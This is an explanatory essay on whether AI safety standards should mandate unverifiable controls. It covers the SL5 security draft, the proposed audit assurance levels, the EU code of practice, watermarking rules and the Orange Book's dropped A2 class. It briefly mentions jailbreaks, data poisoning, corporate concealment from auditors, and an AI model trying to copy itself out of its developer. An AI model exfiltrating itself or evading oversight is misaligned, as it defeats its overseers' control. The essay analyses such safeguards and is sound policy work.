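# Should AI safety standards mandate controls nobody yet knows how to verify?

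## What does it mean to require a control that nobody can verify?

A safety standard is a published list of what a product, process or organisation must have or do to count as safe. Each safeguard on the list is a control, such as an access limit, a detector or a review step before release. Most controls enter a standard after industry has learned both to build them and to check for them, but some recent standards for artificial intelligence (AI) require controls before then. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft meant to protect against attacks by the most capable states, requires developers to screen all outside data for content planted by an attacker, even though it describes robust detection of such content as still an open research problem.

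Computer security faced the same choice in the 1980s and 1990s. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1983 scale for rating secure computers, required mathematical proof about a system's design for its top rating, when the tools for such proofs were still crude. The dispute over whether AI standards should also require more than current tools can readily verify is partly about AI and partly about how people behave when they have to satisfy a standard.

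### Who writes, who tests and who signs

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a water pipe to illustrate a standard. A committee could write a performance standard, which would set the pressure the pipe must withstand and give a test method but leave the manufacturer free to choose the material. Or it could write a design standard, which would prescribe copper of a certain gauge and diameter, whatever the effect on the pipe's performance.

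A testing laboratory puts a sample of the manufacturer's pipe under pressure and reports the result. Someone then has to decide whether the result shows that the pipe meets the standard, and sign a statement saying so. The statement is called a supplier's declaration if the manufacturer signs it and a certification if an independent body does. An accreditation body checks that the laboratories and certifiers are competent. A scheme owner, which may be a regulator, a trade association or a purchasing agency, decides who must check what, and how often.

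Many requirements can't be checked with a laboratory test. An inspector can examine an installation and use professional judgement. An auditor checks whether an organisation's records and practices match its claims or a standard. Auditing suits AI companies because much of the risk lies in how staff make decisions and guard their systems. Verification is narrower and underlies both inspection and auditing. It means showing, by test, measurement, proof or inspection, that a particular control is present and works as required.

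In computer security, "evaluation" usually means the technical examination of a product against a standard, and "certification" means the official statement that the product passed. But in the Orange Book years, the US defence community also used "certification" for the technical examination of an installed system, and "accreditation" for the formal permission to operate it.

Assurance is justified confidence that a thing has the properties claimed for it. *Computers at Risk* (National Research Council, 1991), a review of American computer security, illustrates the idea with two painted picnic tables of the same size, only one of which is made of pressure-treated lumber. Both seat the same number of people, so their functionality is identical, but a buyer who knows about the lumber has better grounds for expecting the treated table to last. An assurance tier is a step on a ranked scale of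 how strong the evidence must be. The Orange Book's top class, A1, required the same security features as the class below it but stronger evidence that they worked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-step scale for audits of AI developers and judges the upper two steps not yet feasible.

### Four combinations of control and test

A standard can require a control when the control doesn't exist yet, when no test for it exists yet, or when neither exists. Arguments about "unachievable" standards often go wrong because the parties have different cases in mind.

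**The control and the test both exist.** The water pipe is an example. Manufacturers can make pipes that hold the required pressure, and laboratories can test whether they do. Disputes are about cost and how high to set the required pressure.

**The control is immature, but a test exists.** Automatic emergency braking in cars is a current example. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires cars on a test track to stop without touching a dummy vehicle or pedestrian, at speeds up to 62 mph. Carmakers asked for leniency, such as allowing contact at very low speeds or a pass on five runs out of seven, but the agency refused. Their trade association said that only one model-year 2023 car in the agency's research had avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario with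 a vehicle ahead. Even that car failed some runs of the hardest test. The agency replied that the car cost less than average and had not been designed to meet the rule. It described the rule as technology-forcing, meaning that it sets a target beyond existing technology to make industry develop what is needed. The association went to court, and Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025) quotes its complaint that the rule was "practically impossible with available technology."

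**The control exists, but the test is immature.** A carpenter can build a picnic table from treated lumber, and a customer who can't tell from the paint can at least saw through a leg to check. Software had no comparable test in 1991, as the National Research Council explained. A direct check would start by writing the security policy in a formal language, then use a computer to show that the top-level design matches the policy, that the program matches the design, and that the compiled code matches the program, perhaps continuing down into the hardware. The tools of the day could not carry the proofs that far, and testing could not cover every case. So evaluators relied on indirect evidence such as design documents, development practices and the trustworthiness of the staff. The Council noted that, as a result, if two products were identical, the one with security-cleared developers and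 extensive documentation would get the higher rating.

**Neither the control nor the test exists.** Suppose a childcare agency had to employ only sitters who will never lose their temper. No training produces such people, and no interview identifies them. The screening requirement in the SL5 draft probably falls in this category too. Nobody yet knows how to build the detector, and probably nobody knows how to test it either, because the draft assumes attackers with expertise years ahead of anything public, and a tester has no sample of their methods.

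A test matters because it makes failure visible. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the braking deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, on the grounds that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected." The proposal is a setback for the rule, but everyone can see it and argue about it. Without a track test, the deadline could have arrived on schedule, each carmaker could have filed a document describing its braking system, and nobody could have shown that any system fell short.

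By convention, a standard may require a control that does not exist yet, but failing to include a way to test for it is considered a drafting fault. The US vehicle-safety statute lets NHTSA demand technology that industry has yet to develop, but every standard must be practicable and use objective terms. Carnahan and Phelps likewise want standards to contain requirements for objective verification.

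### Binding, conditional and informative requirements

Requirements also vary in force. A fire code might require an extinguisher in every restaurant kitchen, require sprinklers in any building above a certain height, and recommend a yearly drill in an appendix. The extinguisher requirement is binding, so anyone who claims to meet the code must have one. The sprinkler requirement is conditional because it applies only when a trigger is met, in this case the building's height. The drill is informative, meaning that it is offered as guidance and no one fails for skipping it.

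A trigger can be a date, a size or an event. The SL5 draft uses a level of capability, applying its strictest protections to AI models that pass thresholds the developer itself designates. That kind of trigger needs its own test to establish whether a model has passed a threshold.

A voluntary standard binds only those who claim to follow it, until a legislature or a large customer makes it a condition of doing business. Even a binding requirement doesn't guarantee an independent check. Under the drafting rules of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, a standard can't make independent assessment the only option and must also let manufacturers do the assessment themselves. Any obligation to use an independent assessor therefore has to come from outside the standard.

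If a requirement is binding but has no test, the assessor must decide whether it has been met without any known way to tell. Making the requirement conditional postpones that decision. Putting the control in informative text avoids the decision, but then nobody is obliged to implement the control.

### Two predictions

Supporters of demanding standards expect them to create a market for verification tools, which have few buyers until somebody has to verify something. Once a standard sets the goal, buyers can put it in their contracts, vendors can plan for it, and research funders have a definite gap to fill. The National Research Council thought rating scales had this power because they tend to determine what buyers specify and what vendors build, and because having only a few ratings combines scattered demand into a customer base large enough to repay the development cost. Thiergart and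 colleagues point out that security features in AI chips take years to develop and that a customer cannot influence a chipmaker's plans after the fact. If the need may arise suddenly, a standard written only once the technology is mature could come too late. Their draft also requires developers to isolate incoming data until it has passed automated checks and human review, and to invest in detection research, so it does not rely entirely on a breakthrough.

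Sceptics expect such a requirement to produce paperwork, even if everyone involved is honest. An assessor with a deadline and no test will mostly examine documents, and vendors will learn to write the documents that satisfy assessors. The result is box-ticking, in which vendors produce the evidence an assessor accepts without gaining the property the requirement was for. Sceptics also argue that a certificate that costs less than the real safeguard removes the commercial reason to build the safeguard and reassures buyers who would otherwise have stayed wary. The Council believed strongly in the power of ratings, but worried that they misled inexperienced users into thinking that choosing a suitably rated product would solve a complex security problem. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more demanding audits of AI companies, list the risk of a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent problems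 for their own proposal.

Even without the market story, there is a reply to the sceptics: leaving out every requirement that nobody can yet verify tends to fix the standard at whatever is easy to test. Carnahan and Phelps mention a coffee pot whose safety standard covers the cord but not the heating element, so a pot could pass and still burn the house down. Computer security ratings under the Orange Book had similar gaps. When the National Research Council reported in 1991, none of the rated computers included network software in the evaluated product, though many of them were going to be connected to networks, and for some the connection would formally void the rating. The government-funded LOCK project aimed beyond the highest class, but its extra security could not earn a higher rating. The Council noted an argument that no vendor would have built such a system without public money,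 since a vendor could not substantiate the extra security through evaluation and a buyer had no agreed way to ask for it.

The same report records that the National Computer Security Center, which ran the evaluations, considered it premature to adopt criteria for a leading approach to integrity (protecting data from improper changes) because formal models of it did not yet exist. The Council found this inconsistent, because the Orange Book required correspondence to a formal model only from its middle classes upwards. Most of the rated systems in commercial use were in lower classes, so integrity criteria were being withheld from them for lack of models that their classes did not require.

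This is a good argument against leaving such controls out of a standard, but a weaker one for making them binding, since an informative or conditional clause would also keep attention on the hard problem.

### What would tell the predictions apart

Both predictions are about what happens after a standard is published, so they can be tested against the history of earlier standards. Four kinds of evidence are relevant.

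| Evidence | If the text created a market | If the text produced paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| How many reached the tier | Numbers grow as better tools cut the cost | Few try, or numbers grow while the engineering stays the same |
| Which tools appeared, and who paid | Firms seeking the rating buy or fund new tools | The money goes to consultants and documents |
| Resistance to attack | Certified products hold out better than comparable uncertified ones | Certified products do no better than comparable uncertified ones |
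| What happened to the requirement later | Its authors keep it and attach a sharper test | Its authors waive or drop it, or it survives with no failures on record |

None of these is conclusive by itself. A top tier might be nearly empty because the requirement was impossible or just because customers did not want to pay for it, and it might be crowded because of better engineering or laxer assessors.

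It is hard to tell whether a standard led to the verification tools that followed it. NHTSA supported its braking rule with results from an insurance-industry institute. In one test at 43.5 mph, the share of vehicles that avoided the target on every run rose from 10 percent for the 2023 model year to 56 percent for 2024. But the agency issued its final rule in May 2024, after carmakers had designed their 2024 models, so the rule can hardly have caused the jump. Likewise, when a verification tool appears after a standard calls for one, its funders might have paid for it anyway.

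Resistance to attack is the result closest to a standard's purpose, and probably the hardest to measure. Highly rated products may be smaller and simpler than their ordinary rivals, and may run in guarded buildings where few attackers can reach them. If they have few known break-ins, the guards might be the reason. A fair comparison needs products of similar size and purpose, facing attackers of similar skill.

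A postponement is ambiguous evidence about a requirement. NHTSA attributes its proposed delay to slow progress in the technology, while the road-safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary. A requirement that stays in force for decades with no recorded failures appears to work better than a postponed one, but it may work worse if assessors never had a way to fail anyone.

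## Which AI standards and laws already ask for what cannot be checked?

The SL5 draft is the clearest case, because it states which of its requirements nobody knows how to meet. Other texts ask for safeguards that are "appropriate" or "sufficiently robust", or leave developers to write the requirement themselves. With these texts, the same difficulty appears only when an auditor asks what would count as a failure.

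### The SL5 draft

Security Level 5 is the top of a five-step scale for protecting a model's weights, published in 2024 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group behind the draft, acknowledges on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at the leading AI developers falls short of the level. It also expects that, without a change of course, developers will automate AI research before they reach Security Level 5.

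Thiergart and colleagues consider an attack operation comparable to 1,000 leading experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their draft takes 43 controls from 10 families in NIST SP 800-53, an American government catalogue of security controls that leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. The draft fills in some of these blanks and adds guidance.

One catalogue entry tells organisations to examine data crossing between security zones for "unsanctioned information", and lets them define the term. The SL5 draft specifies three kinds of attack on AI models: poisoned data, which corrupts a model during training; jailbreaks, which get a model to drop its restrictions; and adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model misread them. Developers must screen everything a model could take in, including prompts, code, configuration files and video, with detectors that "must resist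 adversarial bypass attacks". Nobody yet knows how to build such a detector, and an appendix to the draft lists how to test or certify one as an open question.

An assessor could still check many of the requirements today because they are ordinary engineering. Incoming data must wait in a staging area physically separate from internal systems, and the transfer mechanism must block anything unscreened. The developer must keep samples of the attacks it catches and record which version of the detector screened which data, so that it can rescan old data when a better detector becomes available.

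But the isolation is a weaker fallback than it sounds. The staging area ensures that all data goes through the detector, yet an attack that fools the detector still gets through. Under the detailed control, a person sees only the data that the detector has flagged or could not process, and the developer may review just a sample of that. The draft's summary is less clear, and could be read as promising that a person looks at everything. The developer also sets the detection thresholds, by weighing false alarms against misses in its own risk assessment.

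Few of the other controls have this problem. For example, the draft limits how fast data can physically leave the enclosure that holds the weights, so that a thief who has beaten every other defence still can't get them out in a reasonable time. A terabyte of weights would take about three months to leave through a link capped at one megabit per second. Engineers can build and measure such a cap, although the draft hasn't yet set the number. A laboratory can also measure whether the shielded racks weaken escaping electromagnetic signals by the required 100 decibels.

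The draft requires AI chips that can deny the host computer access to their memory even when an attacker controls the host. This control is immature, but at least part of it can be tested. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the host's processor for that protection, and commercial suppliers do not design against physical attack. Once a suitable chip exists, though, a developer can take a sample from the delivery, try to read its memory from the host, and try to make it accept unsigned code. The draft requires acceptance checks of this kind. It is harder to stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. Current products have no mechanism against this, and the draft leaves open whether the approaches it suggests will work for normal training and use of a model.

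An auditor can confirm that a company followed the draft's staff vetting procedure without learning whether it has hired a spy. The draft sorts every job into five levels of sensitivity. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, people in the upper two levels also go through interviews, and rescreening takes place every 13 to 18 months.

Thiergart and colleagues put three questions at the front of their document as unresolved:

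- whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help;
- whether robust detection of planted content is achievable at all;
- whether long-distance links between sites can withstand a state attacker, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series.

The last question has large commercial consequences. Unless such links can be made secure, developers would have to move large amounts of data between weight enclosures on encrypted physical media, which could rule out training one model across several sites. The paper invites evidence on all three questions and says that this evidence may change the requirements.

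The draft SL5 standard was written early to give developers enough time to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. That is a strong reason for setting requirements now for buildings and chips, which have to be ordered years ahead, but a weaker one for the detector, which nobody knows how to design. The detector first needs research, and the draft calls for developers to invest in it without saying how much, on what, or how anyone would know that they had done enough.

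Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its secure facilities. The authors list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### An audit scale whose top half is empty

The SL5 draft is mostly a list of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues instead ask how much an outsider could justifiably believe about an AI company after auditing it. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much access the auditor gets and how much deception the audit could detect. The dates and costs below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

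| Level | What the auditor gets | What can still slip through | When feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or more with one system, through an ordinary software interface, plus some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months with the company's records, samples of its logs, and interviews with staff | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with some investment | $1 million or more |
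| AAL-3, high | Several years with full access to the models and authority to examine anything | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027, if large investments begin soon | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with tamper-evident logs, hardware testing and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that even well-funded designers have not thought of | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition | Several million dollars a year |

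The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. Its summary rules out both higher levels for now, but the body is slightly less firm about AAL-3, calling it at least "very difficult" today.

An AAL-3 auditor should be able to support the claim that the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. The company can easily comply by refraining from such runs, but outsiders don't yet have a mature way to confirm that it has. Much of what the upper levels are supposed to establish also relies on controls that exist but can't yet be tested reliably.

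Brundage and colleagues identify three obstacles. The worst is completeness, because an auditor can study everything the company shares and still miss what it withheld. The omission can be tiny, since an engineer can disable a safety feature with a small change or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. The second obstacle, familiar from arms control, is that the information that would convince an outsider is often exactly what the company or its government most needs to keep secret. The third is that a finding can go out of date almost immediately, so the higher levels require constant monitoring.

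The paper recommends both cryptographic tools and human supervision. It calls for funding "compute accounting", which tracks what a company's processors have been doing and so limits how much hidden training could have taken place. It describes zero-knowledge proofs as promising. These are a mathematical technique that lets a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, though they are still too slow for use at scale. The paper also recommends that independent teams attack the verification tools by faking records or building hidden systems. For human supervision, it suggests rewards for whistleblowers and auditors who work inside the company with the access of an employee, an arrangement American regulators already use for the largest banks and for nuclear plants.

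Some of this has been tried. For example, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets an outsider evaluate a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use. The paper recommends that the leading companies start AAL-3 pilots immediately, using whatever methods are available, and publish what fails.

Unlike the SL5 draft, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are levels that nobody has to reach, so nobody can fail them and an auditor has no reason to pretend that a company has met them. They serve as a research programme. That would change if a customer wrote one of them into a contract too early. This could happen, because the paper also urges governments to require audits "at a specified level of assurance" when they buy AI for areas such as health and defence. The definitions are not ready for that use. The paper calls them preliminary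 sketches and calls for a new oversight body to specify them more rigorously.

### "Appropriate" safeguards in the European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out one way of meeting them. The part on safety and security applies only to what the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* describes as a small number of providers, which the independent experts who led the drafting assumed to be between 5 and 15. Signing is voluntary, and a provider can show by other means that it complies with the Act, but the duties themselves are binding. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, they have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now demand information, access to a model or even its recall.

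The central requirement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is that safety measures must be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its examples of such pressure include jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains a model to strip out its safeguards. The text does not say how many hours of attack a safeguard should survive, who should attack it, or what failure rate is acceptable, so it is hard to call this a requirement with a test. Testers can show that a safeguard is breakable by breaking it, but failing to break it shows rather little, and the text does not say whether either result would satisfy the requirement. The control itself is also immature, since SL5 treats robust resistance to jailbreaks as part of what remains unsolved.

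The chapter's glossary makes the demand stricter by defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or newer methods that go beyond the state of the art. Read literally, this means a provider whose risk is unacceptable under every existing method has to invent a better one or hold the model back. Under the chapter, signatories may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for safeguards being circumvented or switched off. The lack of a working safeguard is therefore supposed to stop the model, which is a stronger requirement than the SL5 draft's instruction to invest in research.

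The weak point is that the provider decides what "acceptable" means. It must define risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and justify them to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The chapter requires the tiers to be "measurable" but uses no such word for the safeguards that a tier triggers. For the safeguards, the provider submits a description of what it has done, how this meets the requirement, and what the limits are.

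Some immature controls appear only as examples. The chapter's list of possible safety measures runs from filtering training data, which is routine, to "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour, which no developer has shown it can give for a large general-purpose model. Because the list is illustrative, developers can comply without providing the guarantees. Including them suggests a direction for developers, though it is hard to see what harm or how much good this does.

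The security requirements are firmer. Each provider has to name the attackers it intends to withstand, and the minimum includes an outside group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That group is far weaker than the 1,000 people with secret methods whom SL5 is meant to stop, but a company can hire ten experienced professionals to try to break in, and nobody can hire the SL5 attacker. If the ten failed, that would not prove the system secure, but it would be evidence that it meets the stated requirement. The minimum also covers insiders, and the glossary counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as one of them, which a red team of ten people cannot stand in for.

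### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark their output in a machine-readable way. FEDIL's *AI Act update*, written for Luxembourg's industry, says the mark is meant to let others detect that the output is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art.

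The marking duty took effect in two stages during 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes the amending regulation of July 2026, which postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk AI systems. The regulation delayed the marking duty only briefly. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older ones by 2 December.

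Adding a mark is easy, and so is checking that a fresh file has one. Methods for making marks robust are still immature, but there is an obvious way to test robustness, by cropping the picture, compressing the recording or paraphrasing the text and then looking for the mark again. The duty resembles the American braking rule in being testable.

Because of the qualifier, a failed test does not by itself show that a provider has broken the rule. A car that touches the dummy fails however difficult its maker says braking is, but a provider whose mark disappears when somebody paraphrases a paragraph can reply that no mark would have survived. A regulator then has to judge what was feasible for that type of content at a reasonable cost. The qualifier is a sensible way to avoid requiring the impossible, but it also gives providers less reason to improve the technology, because a provider that shows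 a better mark is possible can then be held to it, along with everyone else. Much depends on whether technical standards define what counts as feasible and whether somebody keeps them up to date.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and Illinois's SB 315, which adds annual independent audits from 2028. All three rely heavily on safety frameworks, documents in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit the dangers of its models. The laws do not list the safeguards a model must have.

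This makes the laws easy to comply with on paper but awkward to audit. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that existing regulations contained few substantive standards to audit against, because they generally required companies only to have some kind of safety and security policy. An auditor in Illinois will probably spend most of the time comparing a company with its own framework. If the company has promised to run a particular test before every release, the auditor can ask for the results and the date. But if it has promised "adequate" protection, the auditor must decide what is sufficient, as in Europe, without the Commission's glossary.

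The state laws therefore don't fall into any one of the four combinations of control and test. The developer's wording decides, commitment by commitment.

Frameworks cover models that do not exist, so they have to deal with safeguards that nobody can specify yet. Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, left its fourth safety level undefined as too far from the systems of the day. Anthropic promised to write the evaluations for that level before training any model that reached the third. Whether those evaluations exist by then can be checked, but their existence doesn't show that they are any good.

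The European Commission's chapter commits everyone who signs it to this kind of forward planning. A provider's framework must normally include at least one tier of capability that its model has not reached, an estimate of when a model will reach it, and a description of the safeguards the model would then need. The description need only be "high-level", so a framework can be complete even if it names a safeguard that the provider does not know how to build.

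The chapter requires providers to review their framework at least every twelve months once a model is on the market, and sooner if something undermines it. They must assess whether they followed the framework and whether it is adequate for the risks expected over the following year. Records and interviews can show reasonably well whether a company followed its framework. But if a safeguard is still only a high-level description, the reviewer has little except the company's own reasoning with which to judge adequacy. The AI Office receives the whole framework, while the public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

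Letting developers write their own rules also rewards vague commitments. A developer that commits to a precise safeguard, with a number and a date, runs a much greater risk of failing an audit than a competitor that promises to take appropriate measures at the appropriate time. If compliance with a law depends mainly on whether a company kept its word, the competitor may well end up with the better record.

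## Why did the Orange Book's authors remove the class nobody could meet?

The SL5 standard keeps a requirement that its drafters admit nobody yet knows how to meet. The Orange Book originally had a whole class of such requirements at the top of its scale, but dropped it before publication. Its authors thought it made no sense to rate products against something beyond the state of the art, and expected to have to rewrite the class anyway if the technology caught up. Later events mostly support that decision, although the Orange Book was too optimistic about what engineers could already do in the classes it kept.

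### A level for the future

The scale grew out of a Defense Department plan to evaluate commercial operating systems in a laboratory. *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems* (Nibaldi, 1979), a report for the non-profit research company MITRE, proposed seven levels of protection, numbered 0 to 6. Up to Level 3, confidence in a product would come from careful construction and testing. Higher levels relied on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof, usually checked by computer. At Level 4 the developer would prove that the design obeyed the security policy, and at Level 5 that the program carried out the design. Level 6 extended formal verification to the object code (the instructions the machine runs) and the hardware.

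By 1979 researchers had verified the design of one small system by hand and were building tools for larger ones. They could also verify small programs, but even simple proofs took an enormous amount of processing, and the methods could not handle several processes running at once. Nibaldi could suggest only informal checking for the step from program to object code. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer, one of the Orange Book's main authors, quotes Nibaldi's description of Level 6 as offering confidence "only imaginable from today's technology". Nibaldi did not expect verification to reach that level in the 1980s.

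Including such a level in a discussion paper did little harm. Nibaldi was describing kinds of systems more than setting rules, and expected the criteria to "grow and mature" as people learned more about protecting computers.

### The draft of May 1982

In 1981 the Defense Department set up the centre that became the National Computer Security Center, to rate commercial products and publish a list for buyers. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, the 1985 edition of the Orange Book, lists three purposes for the criteria in its preface: to provide users with a yardstick, to guide manufacturers, and to give buyers a basis for purchase specifications. A class that no product can reach serves only the second purpose, and only in the long run.

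The writing group first had to decide whether to have a ranked scale. A MITRE report proposed that developers choose requirements from separate lists to suit each application. Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, replied that procurement officers need a short ranked list because they are experts in buying, not in comparing technical designs. Schell won the argument, and he also suggested that the group model each class on a real product or project, so that every class would have a worked engineering example.

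Schaefer reproduces the classes and models from the May 1982 draft. The lowest class, D, was for products that had failed to qualify for a higher one.

| Class | What set it apart | Model |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users log in and decide who may use their files | Unix |
| C2 | The system can log security events and trace them to individuals | RACF and ACF2, add-ons for an IBM mainframe system |
| B1 | The system labels data by classification and enforces the labels | GCOS, an older system with security added later |
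| B2 | The labels cover everything users can reach, and developers look for hidden leaks | The commercial version of Multics |
| B3 | Security code runs separately from everything else | A planned redesign of Multics |
| A1 | The developer formally verifies the design | KVM/370, KSOS, SCOMP and SACDIN |
| A2 | The developer formally verifies the finished system against the design | None |

Not all the models were finished products. Lipner writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the Multics redesign belonged to an Air Force programme that had collapsed in 1976, early in the design phase. The models for A1 were government-funded developments. But the authors could not name even a cancelled project for A2. Their draft placed A1 "just at the state-of-the-art" for practical systems and A2 "well beyond" it.

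To reach A2, a developer would have needed a machine-checkable way to show that the finished system conformed to its verified design. The developer would also have had to analyze the hardware formally and consider tools such as compilers, which translate a program into object code. Lipner adds that everyone on the development team would have needed a security clearance.

### How A2 became a page of guidance

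Readers sent in enough comments on the draft to fill several file drawers, and the authors missed their October 1982 publication date by ten months. In some of the comments, developers lobbied for the best possible rating for their own products. Schaefer credits the developers with helping to remove impossible or ambiguous requirements, but he attributes the removal of A2 to the authors' own reasoning.

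The class survived for most of this period. Schaefer recalls it was still there in January 1983. Lipner had copies of the three drafts from the lead author, Sheila Brand, and found the class in all of them, including the final one. Schaefer dates that draft to 27 January, so the authors probably cut the class between then and publication on 15 August. By his account, they saw no sense in keeping a class whose requirements they had defined as beyond the state of the art. They would also have had to redefine it if anyone made code-level verification practical.

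The decision was consistent with a general drafting rule. Jelen's *A Stab at A2 Criteria*, a later article in a National Security Agency journal, explains that the authors applied a "sanity check" to every requirement: at least three worked examples of the technique had to exist. They considered it unfair to make a vendor do research in order to sell a commercial product. The rule let them include A1, although no company was selling an A1 system in 1982, but it did not let them require techniques that researchers had yet to demonstrate.

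The authors had also fitted A1's requirements to the tools then available. Jelen points out that a developer could mix formal and informal arguments to show that the design matched the security policy. The argument that the program matched the design could be entirely informal.

In place of A2, the Orange Book has a page headed "Beyond Class (A1)". The Orange Book says there that most of the improvements it envisions are "beyond current technology", that the discussion is intended to guide future work, and that the requirements will become more explicit as analysis techniques improve. The page keeps much of the old A2 in outline, including verification of the source code "where feasible", correct compilers and hardware, and cleared staff in a secure facility. It still uses "must" in several places, but it defines no class, so no evaluator could award or refuse a rating because of it.

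The naming scheme left room for A2 to return. Dan Edwards, another author, had modelled the labels on bond ratings, with numbers that rise as the requirements get harder. This prevented anyone from later adding an easier class below C1 or B1, but the centre could always add a harder one above A1.

### The models that failed their own classes

The worked examples disappeared too. Lipner found that the authors had already removed them from an internal draft, and Schaefer says only that the examples "got forgotten along the way". Losing them probably did more damage than losing A2, because it affected classes that vendors were trying to reach.

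The first embarrassment came in 1984, when evaluators gave a C1 rating to IBM's RACF, the product the Orange Book's authors had used as a model for C2. Schaefer, who presented the certificate, recalls being more embarrassed than IBM's representative. He attributes the rating to RACF's logging, the feature for which it had been chosen as a model, because IBM let customers switch it off to gain speed. Lipner instead remembers that a new file could contain data left over from a deleted one, and that IBM's engineers thought preventing this would slow the system too much. The rival product ACF2 did prevent it, and received a C2 rating. RACF was the only product ever to be rated C1.

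KVM/370, a model for the top of the scale, would have fallen much further, to a D. It divided an IBM mainframe into virtual machines, simulated computers that each run their own operating system, and used a small security core to keep them apart. Schaefer says that it satisfied all of A1's requirements for architecture and formal verification. But several people could share one virtual machine, and the core had no way to link actions inside it to individual users. KVM/370 therefore failed the rules on individual access in C1 and on individual accountability in C2, which every higher class also includes.

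Without the examples, evaluators had only the wording to go by. Most of them had not written the criteria, and when they asked the authors what a term meant, the authors often disagreed with one another. C2, for instance, requires a system to control access to "named objects" such as files and programs. Evaluators and vendors had to argue over questions such as whether a channel through which two running programs exchange data counts as a named object, with no agreed product to point to.

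Some of the examples contradicted the text, so keeping them would not have been enough. But checking RACF against the final wording of C2 before publication would have revealed that either the wording or the example was wrong.

Schaefer later concluded that the authors had overestimated how much of their material was "reduced to practice", meaning that engineers had made it work in real systems. They learned this only by publishing the book and trying to evaluate products against it. For example, B3 requires systems to let users list both who may open a file and who may not. The authors had not noticed that they needed a rule for someone on both lists, directly or through a group, and as far as Schaefer knows, nobody ever settled the question satisfactorily. The rule about three worked examples was therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because examples could show that a technique had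 worked somewhere, but not that the authors had described it properly or that it would work alongside the other requirements.

### Would a published A2 have helped?

If the Orange Book had kept class A2, more buyers would probably have demanded it, and no supplier could have delivered it. Schaefer reports that many military customers asked for A1 products when B1 would have been enough, because they wanted the best system that money could buy. At least one contract demanded an A2 product so that it would not become obsolete, although the published book contained no such class. Even a class with one qualifying product caused trouble. When Multics was the only system rated B2, a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force specify that class, on the grounds that the requirement was anticompetitive.

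Removing A2 also kept a guess about the future of verification out of a text that soon became hard to change. After August 1983 the centre's managers did not want to reopen the wording, because they needed the rest of the Defense Department to adopt the book as an official standard, which took until December 1985. The 1985 edition did contain some revisions. One passage changed "tamperproof" to "tamper resistant", which is much easier to satisfy. But Schaefer says the centre made no changes based purely on its own experience, and that he and his colleagues had to defend criteria they knew were flawed.

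The authors were right that A2 would need redefining. When Jelen and a colleague drafted a new version, no earlier than 1988, they asked for a combination of formal and informal evidence that the source code matched the design. They left compiler verification for a later class, A3. They also added protection against improper changes to data, which was not a distinguishing feature of A2 in the 1982 definition.

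Jelen thought that serious work on an A2 product could not begin without some indication of where it should go. The best argument for publishing A2 draws on this view, but the view only supports describing the goal, which the "Beyond Class (A1)" page already did, if sketchily. Jelen wanted the research and worked examples to come before any official A2. He also expected the government to pay a large share of the development costs of the first products because the market was so small. The LOCK project's extra security could not earn it a better rating. A higher class might have changed that, but only if LOCK could have met the new requirements.

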